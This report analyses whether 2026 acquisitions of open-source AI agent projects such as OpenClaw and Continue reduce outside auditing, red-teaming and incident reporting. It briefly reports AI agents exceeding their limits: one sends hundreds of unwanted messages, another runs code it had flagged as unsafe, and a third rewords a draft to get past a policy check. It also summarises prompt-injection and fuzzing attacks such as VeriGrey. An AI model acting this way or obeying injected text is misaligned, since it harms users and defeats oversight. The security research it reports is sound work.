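# Do acquisitions of open-source AI agent projects reduce outside scrutiny of how agents behave?

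## What is acquired, what outsiders can see, and the argument at issue

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, so that it can act (run commands, send messages, browse the web) as well as answer questions. Some of the most popular agents began as open-source projects, meaning that their developers published the code under a licence that lets anyone read, run, change and share it. During 2026 AI companies hired the developers of some of these projects and bought the firms behind others. OpenAI hired the creator of OpenClaw, a personal agent, in February. Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, bought the open-source coding agent Continue in June. In November Meta bought Conductor, an app that runs several coding agents at once, as Dina (2026) reported in *Meta buys Conductor, the AI coding app that runs agents in parallel*.

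Security firms, academics and ordinary users have found faults in open-source agents partly because they could read and run the code. The question is whether such deals make it harder for them to audit agents, attack them to find faults, and find out when agents fail. That depends on what the buyer acquires and how much outsiders could see before the deal.

### The parts of an agent

Engineers often use the formula "agent = model + harness". The harness, or agent framework, is everything except the model. This software gives the model tools, memory and permissions. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a comparison of the source code of eleven coding agents, credits the formula's popularity to articles by Trivedy at LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents.

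Suppose a user asks an agent to move a meeting. The framework gathers the request, its standing instructions, a list of available tools and whatever it has stored about the user, and sends all of this to the model as text. The model returns text that names a tool, such as a calendar search, and fills in its inputs. If its rules allow that step, the framework runs the tool, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. This repeats until the model returns an answer instead of another tool call. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) uses the same pieces in its formal definition, which counts software as a harness if and only if, while a task is running, it supplies a loop of reasoning, action and observation, an interface to tools, a way to manage what enters the model's context, and control mechanisms such as limits and checks.

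*Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) separates the controls on an agent into two layers. A sandbox enforces a boundary around what the agent can reach, and permissions determine which actions it may take inside that boundary without asking. Either layer can fail while the other still works.

The parts of an OpenClaw agent belong to different people and companies. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework that runs on the user's own device or in the cloud and uses outside models for reasoning, with a choice of models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. It stores its memory in ordinary databases, loads add-on packages called skills that community members write, and acts through the machine's files, terminal and browser. Someone who downloads the OpenClaw code therefore has one part of a working agent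 and the code that connects it to the rest.

| Part of the agent | What an open repository shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Which models the framework can call, and with what settings | Weights (the numbers learned in training) and training data, unless the model's maker publishes them |
| Framework | The loop, the built-in instructions, the permission rules, and usually the history of changes to them | Private changes that a company makes to its own copy |
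| Tools and skills | The code of the bundled ones | The outside services they call |
| Memory | The code that stores and retrieves it | What any particular agent has stored |
| Place where it runs | Default sandbox settings | The real machine, its accounts and its files |

Being able to read an agent's framework is still useful, because the framework helps shape the agent's behaviour. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* notes that the same model can behave very differently under different prompts, tools, memory and execution loops. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) likewise traces safety-critical behaviour to planning, tools, memory and policies, and not to the model's abilities alone. But reading the framework does not show the behaviour itself. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains that one can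 inspect code and configuration before deployment, but not what the agent then does.

Access to an agent's records therefore depends largely on who runs it. A person who runs an open framework at home can keep full logs, read the stored memory and repeat a failed task with a different model. When a company runs the agent on its own servers, the company holds those records and the user sees only what the interface displays, which varies by product. Of the 30 widely used agents that Staufer and colleagues documented at the end of 2025, ten gave detailed traces of the agent's actions and six gave only summarised reasoning.

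Most agents are also fully closed, including 23 of the 30 in the same index. The other seven, which include OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and the browser agent Browser Use, had an open framework. Any effect that acquisitions of open-source projects have on outside scrutiny is therefore limited to a minority of the agents people use.

### Four kinds of deal

Press reports use the word "acquisition" loosely. VentureBeat applied it to OpenAI's deal with Peter Steinberger, the creator of OpenClaw, though the deal it described consisted of a job for Steinberger and a foundation for his code. The broad usage is convenient as long as the writer specifies the kind of deal each time, since different kinds leave different parties in control of the code.

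In a hiring deal, a firm employs a project's creator or team without buying the project. Steinberger's move to OpenAI is an example. Mijares Torres (2026) reported in *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised OpenClaw would continue as an open-source project in a foundation, with OpenAI's support. The licence doesn't have to change in such a deal, but the firm gets the working hours of the person who knows the code best, and perhaps some say over what gets fixed.

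In other deals, a company takes over the project itself and keeps the code open. Mario Zechner wrote pi, the small coding agent underneath OpenClaw, and in April 2026 he took it with him to Earendil, a start-up in which he holds shares. This is not quite one company buying another, but the effect on the code is the same. *I've sold out* (Zechner, 2026) sets out the terms. Earendil owns pi and holds the trademark on its name and logo. The core stays under the MIT licence, which permits nearly any use, including resale. Some later commercial features will have visible source that becomes fully open after a delay, while enterprise features and cloud infrastructure will have no public source at all. Outsiders keep the core but have no claim on the closed code, which an agent that businesses run through Earendil's cloud could come to depend on.

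A buyer can also stop the work, as Cursor did with Continue. Continue (2026) published a final 2.0.0 release and a notice in the project's repository that nobody actively maintains the code any longer and that the repository is read-only for everyone. On its farewell page, the company calls the codebase "freely available as a foundation for others". The Apache 2.0 licence, another permissive one, still applies, as Schock (2026) noted in *Vom Lieblings-Tool zum SpaceX-Konzern*, so anyone may read and reuse the code. But an outsider who finds a flaw in it now has no maintainer to report it to. Customers had until 15 July to export their data before it was deleted, according to DigitalToday. In August SpaceX completed its own purchase of Cursor, for about $60 billion by Schock's account.

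Closure went further at RoboVM, where Zechner had worked earlier. The company had an open-source core for running Java programs on Apple's phones. Xamarin, a competitor, bought RoboVM and soon stopped publishing the core's source. Microsoft then bought Xamarin and shut RoboVM down.

An acquired company's software can also remain available after its hosted service closes. *Meta und OpenAI kaufen Coding-Agent-Startups* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Conductor's cloud service was to close on 20 November 2026, while its local features would continue for the time being. Cirrus Labs, which joined OpenAI, announced that its testing service would end on 1 June 2026 and that it planned to relicense its source-available tools, whose code anyone can read but only some may freely use. A commenter in *Cirrus Labs to join OpenAI*, a discussion thread started by the user seekdeep, saw the deal as more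 a hire of talent than the purchase of a product.

Lastly, an owner can hand the code to a foundation, which holds it on behalf of many contributors so that, at least on paper, no single firm controls it. The Agentic AI Foundation took in four more open-source tools in October 2026 (Deutscher, 2026, *Agentic AI Foundation adds four more open-source AI tools*). Such a transfer can happen without a sale or alongside one of the other deals, as with OpenClaw. A firm can still have influence over a project held by a foundation. VentureBeat pointed out that OpenAI was already sponsoring OpenClaw and might have a say in its direction.

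### External scrutiny and its three channels

External scrutiny is the examination of an agent by people its developer neither employs nor controls, with results the public can read. A company's own testers may be excellent, but they answer to the company. The public learns nothing from an outside test if the findings stay private. For example, the firm PacketLabs ran a penetration test (a commissioned attack) on HubSpot's Breeze agents, but Staufer and colleagues could not find the test's method or results.

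One channel is the independent audit, a planned examination by an outside party with a stated scope, stated access and findings. Nian and colleagues use an example to show what an audit needs. A company's agent reads customer records, drafts an email and sends it, and the next day the recipient reports that it contained information it should not have. The auditor has to establish what happened, whether it broke a policy, and who or what was responsible. The log might show the query and the email but omit that a policy check had blocked an earlier draft, that the agent had reworded it, and that a human had approved the second attempt. The auditor could not then tell a clean run from a retry that got past the rule. Checking a policy against a record can therefore end in "complied", "violated" or "undecidable", and one field missing from the log format is enough to make a whole class of rules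 undecidable. Nian and colleagues call the presence of good evidence auditability and its later use auditing. An open repository lets outsiders check whether the framework writes such records, but it does not give them access to the records themselves.

Such audits are rare for agents, or at least rarely public. Staufer and colleagues found documented third-party testing for three of 30 agents.

Community red-teaming is cheaper and less orderly. Outsiders attack a system to find its faults, either unpaid or for a bounty. They can attack an open framework without permission by installing their own copy. They can also work in bulk. Nian and colleagues report an automated scan of six well-known open agent projects that produced 617 security findings and rated 269 of them critical. Attackers depend more on an invitation when the product is closed, and 18 of the 30 agents in the index had a bounty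 or a programme for receiving vulnerability reports.

The remaining channel is public incident reporting, in which someone publishes what an agent did wrong in real use. A user may post screenshots, a journalist may follow them up, or the company may issue its own account. Incident reporting doesn't require source code, only someone who notices the failure and is free to describe it.

A deal can damage one channel without affecting the others because the channels depend on different things. If a buyer freezes a repository, this first hurts the people who read its code. Moving users from their own machines to a hosted service may leave the repository unchanged but take away the logs that an incident report would use.

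### Flaws in code and failures of behaviour

Vulnerabilities in an agent's code and failures in its behaviour are discovered in different ways, but people often conflate the two when they talk loosely about "transparency".

OpenClaw provides an example of each. Wang and colleagues cite a code vulnerability, found by Oasis Security, through which a malicious web page could hijack an OpenClaw agent running on the visitor's computer during ordinary browsing, with no plug-in or click required. A researcher can demonstrate such a vulnerability, and a maintainer can patch it. The project can also publish a security advisory, which is a notice about a single vulnerability and usually includes its number in a public register (a CVE). Users then know which versions to avoid.

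The behavioural example comes from Mijares Torres, who reported that an OpenClaw agent "went rogue" and sent hundreds of messages after a user gave it access to iMessage. Such an incident may not come from a faulty line of code. The same request might go smoothly the next day, or with a different model or memory. The incident might also have been caused by an ordinary bug, and the news account gives no cause. People generally see the behaviour before they establish its cause, if they ever do, and the advisory system has no natural place for cases where the cause remains unknown.

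Prompt injection is hard to classify as either a code vulnerability or a behavioural failure. An attacker places text in a web page, message or file, and an agent reads it and wrongly obeys it. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a user asks the agent to summarise a page, and the agent follows hidden text on the page that tells it to disclose information from its context. The framework may have run exactly as written, so it seems best to count such a case as a behavioural failure, and to speak of a code vulnerability only where a specific missing check let the attack through.

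The distinction matters for acquisitions because source code helps outsiders find vulnerabilities far more than it helps them detect misbehaviour. If a buyer closes a repository, outsiders may find many fewer code flaws while users notice strange behaviour about as often as before.

### The argument and its rival

The worry about acquisitions rests on three premises.

1. Open agent projects receive scrutiny that closed ones do not.
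2. Acquisitions take away what that scrutiny depends on: code that is both readable and current, maintainers who respond to reports, contributors with no tie to the owner, and users who run the agent themselves.
3. Nothing else replaces it, whether an independent continuation of the code (a fork), the buyer's own disclosures, or legal duties.

The conclusion depends on all three premises. If open projects get little real scrutiny, acquisitions can't reduce it much. If acquisitions preserve the conditions for scrutiny, or if a fork or a regulator makes up for the loss, they do no lasting harm to scrutiny.

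The agent index gives only faint support to the argument's first premise. Its three agents with documented third-party testing were Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and OpenAI's Codex, and only Codex has an open framework. The rate is therefore one in seven for open frameworks and two in 23 for closed products, and one more audit in either group would change the comparison. Staufer and colleagues also worked mainly from what developers and other public sources documented, so these counts would miss a good deal of informal probing by strangers, which is where open projects should have their advantage.

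Kilo's *Was Cline just acqui-hired by OpenAI?* states the premise about loss most bluntly. It describes a familiar pattern in which, after such events, projects usually stay open in name only, pull requests (proposed changes to the code) slow down and outside contributors vanish. But Kilo makes a coding agent that competes with Cline, and the deal in the title was Kilo's guess. The article is good evidence that developers expect this pattern, but not that it occurs. VentureBeat also found that the open-source community's main concern about OpenClaw was whether it would stay truly open.

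The opposing argument is that an acquirer brings money, security staff and legal accountability that a volunteer project lacks. The money is real. In a post quoted in MacStories' *OpenClaw Creator Peter Steinberger Joins OpenAI*, Steinberger wrote that OpenAI already sponsored the project and had made strong commitments to let him spend time on it. Zechner described the strain of independence before his own deal: two months of three to five calls a day with investors and large companies, and a small son who cried because his father was away. Some projects end without a buyer. TensorZero, an open-source AI tool whose makers had raised $7.3 million, stopped active maintenance in June 2026. Its co-founder Gabriel Bianconi explained in the discussion thread *AI OSS tool repo goes archived over night after raising $7.3M Seed* that the team had decided to wind it down. It is therefore fair to compare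 an acquired project with what would otherwise have happened to it, which will sometimes have been archiving with no further maintenance.

Harrison Chase, LangChain's chief executive, told VentureBeat that his company forbade employees to install OpenClaw on work laptops, and that OpenAI could never release anything so unguarded. He meant this partly as praise for OpenClaw, but it also suggests that a large company, with customers and a reputation to lose, would ship an agent that fails less often. An injured user also has a better chance of redress from such a company than from a volunteer who gave the code away under a licence that disclaims liability. Staufer and colleagues also found the fullest safety reporting at four large firms, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft. The only agent with public information in all eight of their safety fields was Claude Code, a closed product.

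Someone who accepts the three premises can also accept nearly all of this. Money, staff and fear of lawsuits mostly affect how many failures occur, while the premises concern how many of those failures outsiders learn about. The same acquisition could reduce both the number of failures and the share that outsiders learn about, and a count of published failures would not distinguish the two effects.

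### Counting what becomes public

The quantities separate if one writes the count as a product:

public failures = failures that occur × chance an outsider detects one × chance it is published

The last factor is the chance that a failure is published once an outsider has detected it. Multiplying this by the chance of detection gives the visible share, the fraction of an agent's failures that becomes public. An example with invented numbers shows why this share matters more than the number of public failures.

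| | Failures that occur | Chance of detection | Chance of publication | Public failures | Visible share | Failures nobody outside hears of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before a deal | 1,000 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 100 | 10% | 900 |
| After it, with more failures | 5,000 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 100 | 2% | 4,900 |
| After it, with fewer failures | 500 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 10 | 2% | 490 |

Compare the top two rows. The public reads about 100 failures before the deal and 100 after it, and a newspaper reader would conclude that nothing had changed. In fact the agent fails five times as often, outsiders see one failure in fifty where they used to see one in ten, and the hidden remainder has grown from 900 to 4,900. (The agent need not have become worse at its job. If people give it ten times as many tasks after the deal, five times the failures means half the failure rate.)

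The bottom row illustrates the rival argument. The acquirer's engineers have halved the failures, and although the visible share has dropped just as far, fewer failures go unseen than before the deal. At a visible share of 2%, hidden failures fall below the original 900 once total failures drop below about 918, a cut of just over 8%. An acquirer could therefore reduce scrutiny fivefold and still leave the public less exposed to unknown failures. However, outsiders could not confirm this, because they would see the published count fall by 90%, from 100 to 10, when total failures had fallen by only half.

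Nobody outside a company knows how many failures occur, and often nobody inside does either, so the formula helps sort evidence but will seldom yield an estimate. It works better when applied separately to vulnerabilities and behavioural failures, because their chances of detection differ so much. It doesn't cover failures that a company's own staff found and the company disclosed, so those have to be added separately. Readable code, local logs and the freedom to run one's own copy raise the chance of detection. Bounty terms, confidentiality agreements and whether a project routinely issues advisories affect the chance of publication.

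## What outsiders can examine with the source code and without it

How much readable code or a private copy helps an outsider depends on the fault they are looking for. Researchers usually grade access from black-box (inputs and outputs only) to white-box (everything), but they disagree about what lies between. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), grey-box access means a partial view inside the model, such as the activity of its neurons. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) uses the same term for the access of a company that holds an agent's logs but cannot see inside the model. In the 2024 paper, source code is not on the scale and counts as "outside-the-box" access. Asking what an outsider can do is clearer than using these labels.

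### Six levels of access

Suppose an agent that handles someone's email sends a private contract to a stranger.

A person who only uses the product may notice that the contract went out, if the interface shows sent messages or the stranger writes back. Ordinary use exposes failures with visible effects, in the system people actually use. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for this reason that auditors should at least get black-box access. But the user learns little about why the failures happened.

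With a programming interface, which lets software send requests in bulk, an outsider can repeat the task a thousand times with small changes to the incoming emails. These tests give a failure rate and can reveal rare failures and weaknesses to prompt injection. The results may not stay valid for long, because providers update their systems silently, as Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out. If a failure stops appearing, outsiders may be unable to establish why.

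Outsiders who read the code can find faults that nobody has yet triggered. The framework might lack a check on attachments, store a password in plain text, or omit from its logs whether the user approved the message. They can't tell from the code whether the model would send the contract.

Running a modified copy is the first level at which an outsider can do a controlled experiment on the framework. They can put the suspicious email in a test mailbox, record every tool call, and change one thing at a time. If the agent still sends the contract after they switch models, the cause is more likely to be the framework or the tools.

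Logs of real use show cases that testers didn't think of, and the order in which events happened. Dehghantanha and Homayoun imagine an agent at a financial advice firm that starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually makes an unauthorised transaction. The firm can compare its logs, prompts and stored documents, and may find that someone planted a false document. A regulator who sees only the agent's outputs has to infer the cause by probing the agent, and can be much less confident in the answer.

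The model's maker could check whether someone had poisoned the training data, but outsiders can't, with or without the agent's source code. Access to a model's internals also helps evaluators study rare behaviour. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), evaluators who can see the probabilities a model assigns to its possible outputs can estimate its tendencies without drawing thousands of samples.

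| Level of access | Open framework on one's own machine | Closed agent on a company's servers |
|---|---|---|
| Using the product | Yes | Yes |
| Using a programming interface | Yes | If the company offers one |
| Reading the code | Yes | By invitation |
| Running a modified copy | Yes | By invitation |
| Reading logs of real use | One's own in full, other people's if they share them | Whatever the company displays |
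| Examining the model | If its maker publishes the weights | If its maker publishes the weights |

An open framework lets outsiders examine the two middle levels and gives them a better view of their own logs, but it doesn't give them access to anyone else's logs, where most failures in real use would show up.

### What a scan of the code can find

Nian and colleagues define auditability as a property of a particular agent run, measured against a stated set of rules. A run is auditable if its record passes a threshold on each of five conditions. The record must show the actions that matter in enough detail to reconstruct them, cover the phases of the run, including retries and approvals, and contain the fields needed to decide whether the agent followed each rule. It must also let an auditor trace responsibility from the tool that acted back to the person who gave the task. The fifth condition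 is protection from undetected alteration, which Nian and colleagues grade from 0 (no protection) to 3 (a digital signature that a third party can verify).

A log can meet one condition and fail another. For example, a log that lists every tool call but omits the inputs has perfect coverage and is nearly useless. Whoever deploys the agent has to set the thresholds without guidance.

Their code scan looked for security weaknesses and did not measure any of this directly. They reasoned that a system that fails basic security checks is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. In the six open projects, 64% of the 617 findings concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model. Members of the same team had built the scanner, which placed only 134 findings in its highest confidence tier.

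A separate scan of OpenClaw shows why raw counts need care. The scanner produced 680 findings and then classed 615 of them as likely false positives, mostly because OpenClaw gives its extensions broad privileges on purpose. Of the 65 that remained, 31 were confirmed and 34 needed a person to look at them. Most of the 65 concerned credentials, for example secrets written into the code. Anyone who quoted the figure of 680 as a count of flaws would overstate the problem at least tenfold. (OpenClaw's published trust model also excludes some kinds of finding, including prompt injection that bypasses no security boundary.)

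One finding concerned behaviour as much as code. A skill, one of OpenClaw's add-on packages, included an instruction for the agent to edit MEMORY.md, a file that influences what the agent does in later sessions. The skill may not have been malicious, but a malicious one could leave a lasting instruction in the same way. *Security Attack and Defense Strategies for Autonomous Agent Frameworks* (Xu and Chen, 2026) describes this general path, in which hostile text enters through an agent's inputs, leads to an action and persists in what the agent stores.

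An edit like this damages later evidence because the memory file helps explain what the agent does next. If the agent misbehaves three weeks later, an investigator cannot tell from the file whether the user, the agent or an attacker wrote a given line. The agent may also have rewritten the file since, so a replay of the failed task would start from a different memory. Signing the file at that point doesn't repair the damage because, as Nian and colleagues note, a signature is evidence only about the period after signing. An outsider who reads the skill can see this risk before any incident.

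Nian and colleagues examined only open-source projects and did not compare them with closed ones. That comparison needs someone who has been given access to the closed projects.

### Two closed agents and OpenClaw

In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) describe two proprietary agent systems that their team at IBM Research attacked in 2025. One was an assistant that reads bug reports on GitHub, the code-hosting site, and proposes fixes. The testers received its application code, a diagram of its infrastructure and a separate running copy. They say the code mainly saved time and was not strictly necessary, because a determined attacker could infer similar information from outside. The other was a platform on which customers build and publish their own agents, and the testers acted as a customer.

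Both products had serious faults. In the GitHub assistant, someone without permission to change a project's code could hide instructions from human reviewers in a bug report and so influence the assistant's proposed fix. The same route let the testers run arbitrary commands on the hosting servers, despite a list of permitted commands. Because isolation was weak, they could then access stored copies of users' repositories. On the agent-building platform, the model identified some code as possibly unsafe, then wrote and ran it anyway. Data also persisted between sessions, so one customer might have been able to read another's data.

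The companies' own systems did not always log the agents' internal steps, and their monitoring raised no alarm because the malicious actions came from trusted internal services. Full access to a company's logs would still have left some questions about these agents unanswered.

Eykholt and colleagues reviewed OpenClaw's code as it stood in February 2026. They found layers of defence, including lists of approved users and tools, isolated containers and automated checks on skills, but the main session ran outside any sandbox by default, with all the user's privileges. An injected instruction could therefore, in theory, change OpenClaw's own code and switch off its protections. They attribute this risk to letting an agent act as its user, and they think no single patch will remove it. They conclude that proprietary agents have weaknesses similar to those of open ones, despite stricter development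 and review.

Two products and one framework are too few to compare rates, and the tests of the closed products are older. The results differ more clearly in how much the public can do with them. Eykholt and colleagues do not name the two products, so a customer of either cannot learn from the paper that the product was affected. Their team tests both internal and external systems, so the tests of these products may not have been outside tests in the sense used here. Anyone who downloads the February code can check the statements about OpenClaw. Eykholt and colleagues also noticed that a repository containing formal verification work on OpenClaw (mathematical proofs about parts of a system) had disappeared from public view.

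So the first premise should be narrower. Closed agents are examined closely, sometimes by people with better access than most outsiders get, but the owner chooses who examines them, and the public may not learn which product failed.

### Testing an agent while it runs

In *VeriGrey*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested agents by running them rather than judging them from their code. Their method adapts fuzzing, an established technique in which one program feeds another many slightly altered inputs and checks for problems. A conventional fuzzer keeps the inputs that cause new parts of the code to run. This works badly for agents because they can do quite different things while running the same code.

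VeriGrey instead records which tools the agent calls and in what order. It gives the agent an ordinary task and plants a hostile instruction in the data the agent will read. A language model then rewrites the instruction for the next attempt. If a version makes the agent call a new tool, or familiar tools in a new order, VeriGrey keeps it as a starting point for more attempts, even if the attack failed. To record the calls, the tester has to wrap a few lines of code around the points where the agent calls its tools, which an outsider can do with an open framework.

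On AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated email, messaging, travel and banking tasks, VeriGrey achieved 70.7% of the attack goals against an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, while a black-box method achieved 37.7%. Only part of this 33-point gap comes from VeriGrey's access to the agent's tool calls. VeriGrey also has a better way of rewriting attacks, which ties the hostile request to the user's task and doesn't depend on seeing tool calls. When Zhang and colleagues turned off only the tool-call feedback, the score fell to 59.6%, so the feedback added about 11 points overall. It helped most on the hard goals, where it raised the success rate from 21.6% to 43.3%. With two other models, VeriGrey's total lead over the black-box method was 11 and 14 points.

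Zhang and colleagues also tried the method on real agents. Against Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, VeriGrey achieved nine of ten attack goals and the black-box method six. For OpenClaw, they took ten skills that security scanners had already flagged. With each of three models, the original skills led the agent into harmful behaviour in only one case out of ten. After VeriGrey rewrote the skills, the count rose to ten with Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2.5, nine with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and eight with OpenAI's GPT-5.2. These rates are dated, because Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models. Still, the code did not show that the agent would resist nine of the ten flagged skills, or that rewriting them would usually overcome that resistance.

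### Open code around a closed model

Zhang and colleagues write that an agent's distinct behaviours come from the neural network, not the code around it. If that is right, outsiders could study every line of OpenClaw's code and still not know how it will behave when it runs on a closed model, which the provider can change at any time.

Experiments that vary either the model or the framework while holding the other fixed support about half of this. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants*, ran 205 attack tests on OpenClaw and five products that companies had built on it. Both the model and the framework mattered. In OpenClaw, attempts to steal data never succeeded with GPT-5.4-Mini but succeeded 20% of the time with Kimi-K2.5. With Kimi-K2.5 in both frameworks, attempts to spread to other machines succeeded 8% of the time in OpenClaw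 and 67% in KimiClaw, Moonshot AI's hosted version. Each category had about 16 tests on average, so a single case can move these figures by several points, much less than the 59-point gap between OpenClaw and KimiClaw.

Ordinary performance varies in a similar way. In *ClawArena* (2026), a benchmark of how agents cope with changing information, GPT-5.5 scored 68.3 in OpenClaw and 44.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code. Kimi-K2.5 did best in Claude Code, so no ranking of frameworks held across models.

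Reading an agent's source code is a poor way to predict its behaviour. Outsiders can learn more by running a copy, because they can swap the model and keep the framework, or the reverse, to find out which of them a failure depends on. Hosted products seldom allow this. Even with a copy of the framework, outsiders can't explain why a closed model behaves as it does, or repeat the test once the provider has withdrawn that version.

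KimiClaw shares OpenClaw's foundation but failed very differently. Kimi's web interface also blocks messages that contain certain sensitive terms, and a reader of OpenClaw's repository would not find that control there. An audit of open code may reveal little about a hosted product that a company builds from it, which would matter after an acquisition if the repository stayed open while users moved to the hosted version.

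### Whether anyone reads the code

The other objection is that people may not read source code even when it is open to them. Trust in open code often rests on Linus's law, "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", which *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) identifies as the reasoning behind practices such as bug bounties. The law applies only if enough people examine the code, and it does not predict how many will.

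Imtiaz and Williams (2022), in *Are your dependencies code reviewed?*, studied the last ten updates of the 1,000 most downloaded packages in each of four public registries. They counted a change as reviewed if a developer other than its author had checked it. In 52.5% of updates, developers had reviewed only part of the changes, and only 9.0% of packages had full review for every update studied. These figures don't count outside readers, but outsiders are unlikely to read systematically what a project's own developers skipped. Imtiaz and Williams also found that 20.1% of updates included at least one file that was missing from the public repository. Many such files are harmless products of the build process, but they mean the repository doesn't always contain everything users install.

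*Vulnerability Detection in Open Source Software* (2022) recounts a finding often cited in this debate, that files changed by nine or more developers were sixteen times more likely to contain a vulnerability than files with fewer contributors. This is weaker evidence against the value of outside review than it looks, because editing a file is different from reviewing it, and complicated files probably have both more editors and more mistakes.

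Even OpenClaw's author, Peter Steinberger, may not have read all of its code. He said on a podcast in January 2026 that he ships code he doesn't read, according to the summary in Stellar Moments' *Peter Steinberger* (2026). On another podcast, excerpted in StationLM's *#491*, he narrowed this to "the boring parts of code". An outsider may well have been the first person to read some of OpenClaw's code. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) reports that the project gained more than 200,000 stars (users' bookmarks) on GitHub within weeks, which made it an unusually visible target for researchers. An obscure agent with the same licence might not attract the same attention.

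The objection is much weaker than it was a year ago, because AI models now read code in bulk. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that models found under 20% of the vulnerabilities in one academic benchmark at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. The service scans open-source projects for free if their maintainers ask. The developer known as pancake requested a scan of radare2, a program of more than a million lines that he maintains largely alone. In *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026), he says he received 372 reports, could test all of them, and spotted no false positives.

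Results vary a good deal between projects. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Project Glasswing, Anthropic's wider effort to find software flaws with its models. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) covered his account when he had analysed 34 of them. Nineteen were not vulnerabilities, and he had confirmed six as low in severity.

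Neither program is an agent, but the method needs only readable code, so it also works on agent frameworks. A closed framework can be examined this way only if its owner arranges it, and the owner need not publish the results. Inexpensive AI code review therefore makes the difference between open and closed projects larger for code flaws than it was when open projects depended on volunteers' spare time, but it helps much less with behavioural failures.

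The shortage has moved from reading code to checking and fixing the flaws found in it. By early November 2026, Glasswing had produced 37,966 candidate flaws. Poireault reports that an outside researcher counted 5,276 validated as real and distinct, of which 217 had been fixed. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked, private reports for six open projects, though someone in each project still has to act on them.

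If an acquisition takes the maintainer away, as with Continue, the flaws outsiders find stay unrepaired, and attackers can read the same code. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a vulnerability into a working attack, which leaves projects less time to release a fix. Continued scrutiny of an abandoned agent could therefore put its users at greater risk.

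## What earlier acquisitions did to open-source participation and disclosure

The agent deals of 2026 are too recent to show what happens to a project two or three years after a purchase. Companies have been buying open-source projects for much longer, so we can use older purchases to test the second premise, that acquisitions take away what outside scrutiny depends on. Management researchers have counted contributions before and after many deals, and developers have documented a few deals after which they could no longer check something they used to check. The counts are more reassuring than the individual cases, partly because they measure contributions rather than what outsiders can check.

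### Contributions before and after a purchase

Chen, Jin and Xue (2022), in *Flourish or Perish?*, studied company-sponsored projects that anyone may join. They combined GitHub activity with two databases of company deals, SDC Platinum and Crunchbase, according to Eller College of Management's *Eller Research Examines How Acquisitions Impact Open-Source Software Contributions*. They also distinguished the acquired firm's employees from outside contributors, which matters here because only the outsiders could provide external scrutiny.

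Comparing a project's activity before and after a deal could mislead, since activity rises and falls for many other reasons. Chen and colleagues therefore used difference-in-differences, which takes the change in the acquired group and subtracts the change over the same period in a comparison group that had no deal. The numbers below are invented, but the signs of the effects match what the study found.

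| Contributions a month | Before | After | Change | Change in comparison group | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside contributors | 40 | 52 | +12 | +6 | +6 |
| Employees of the acquired firm | 100 | 80 | −20 | +5 | −25 |

Chen and colleagues found that after an acquisition, outsiders contributed more both to the acquired firm's projects and to other open-source projects. Employees contributed less to the acquired firm's projects and more to others. Kilo described a pattern in which outside contributors disappear after a deal and proposed changes take longer to handle. The finding about outsiders contradicts the first part of that pattern. The finding about employees is consistent with the second, because a project whose own staff contribute less will probably take longer to deal with proposed changes.

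Chen and colleagues explain the results by two things contributors are unsure about. Contributors don't know how good a project is, and an acquisition signals that a company with money at stake thought well of it. They also don't know whether the project will continue, which depends partly on how the buyer combines the project's resources with its own.

A rise in outside contributions can hide a loss of expertise. In the invented numbers, outsiders' share of contributions rises from 29% to 39%, but total contributions fall from 140 to 132, and the whole loss is among the people who know the code best. Employees of the sponsoring firm usually review proposed changes and answer vulnerability reports. If they leave, outsiders may be looking at the code more but getting fewer replies.

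After an acquisition, both employees and outsiders shifted effort towards the acquirer's projects and other projects in the community when the acquirer had open-source experience or had projects similar to the ones it bought. An experienced acquirer is likely to have a process for accepting outsiders' code and a public history that they can judge. According to Eller College of Management, Chen advises companies to build up open-source experience in-house and to prepare their processes and onboarding before they buy.

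This has mixed effects on outside scrutiny, since some of the effort goes to the buyer's projects rather than the one it bought. OpenAI has both experience and a similar project, the open-source coding agent Codex. If the pattern holds for agents, some of the people who worked on OpenClaw would shift towards Codex. Outsiders would still be examining an open agent framework, but a different one.

An average across many deals can also hide the fact that contributions rose after some and fell after others. *Collaboration post‐acquisition*, in the *Strategic Management Journal*, covers 143 acquisitions of firms that worked with partners on 298 open-source projects, and it sorts the deals by the buyer's motive. Contributions from the acquired firm and its partners tended to rise when the buyer wanted to protect the fit between the technology it was buying and the partners who worked on it. When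 the buyer wanted to extract code or staff for use elsewhere, contributions typically declined.

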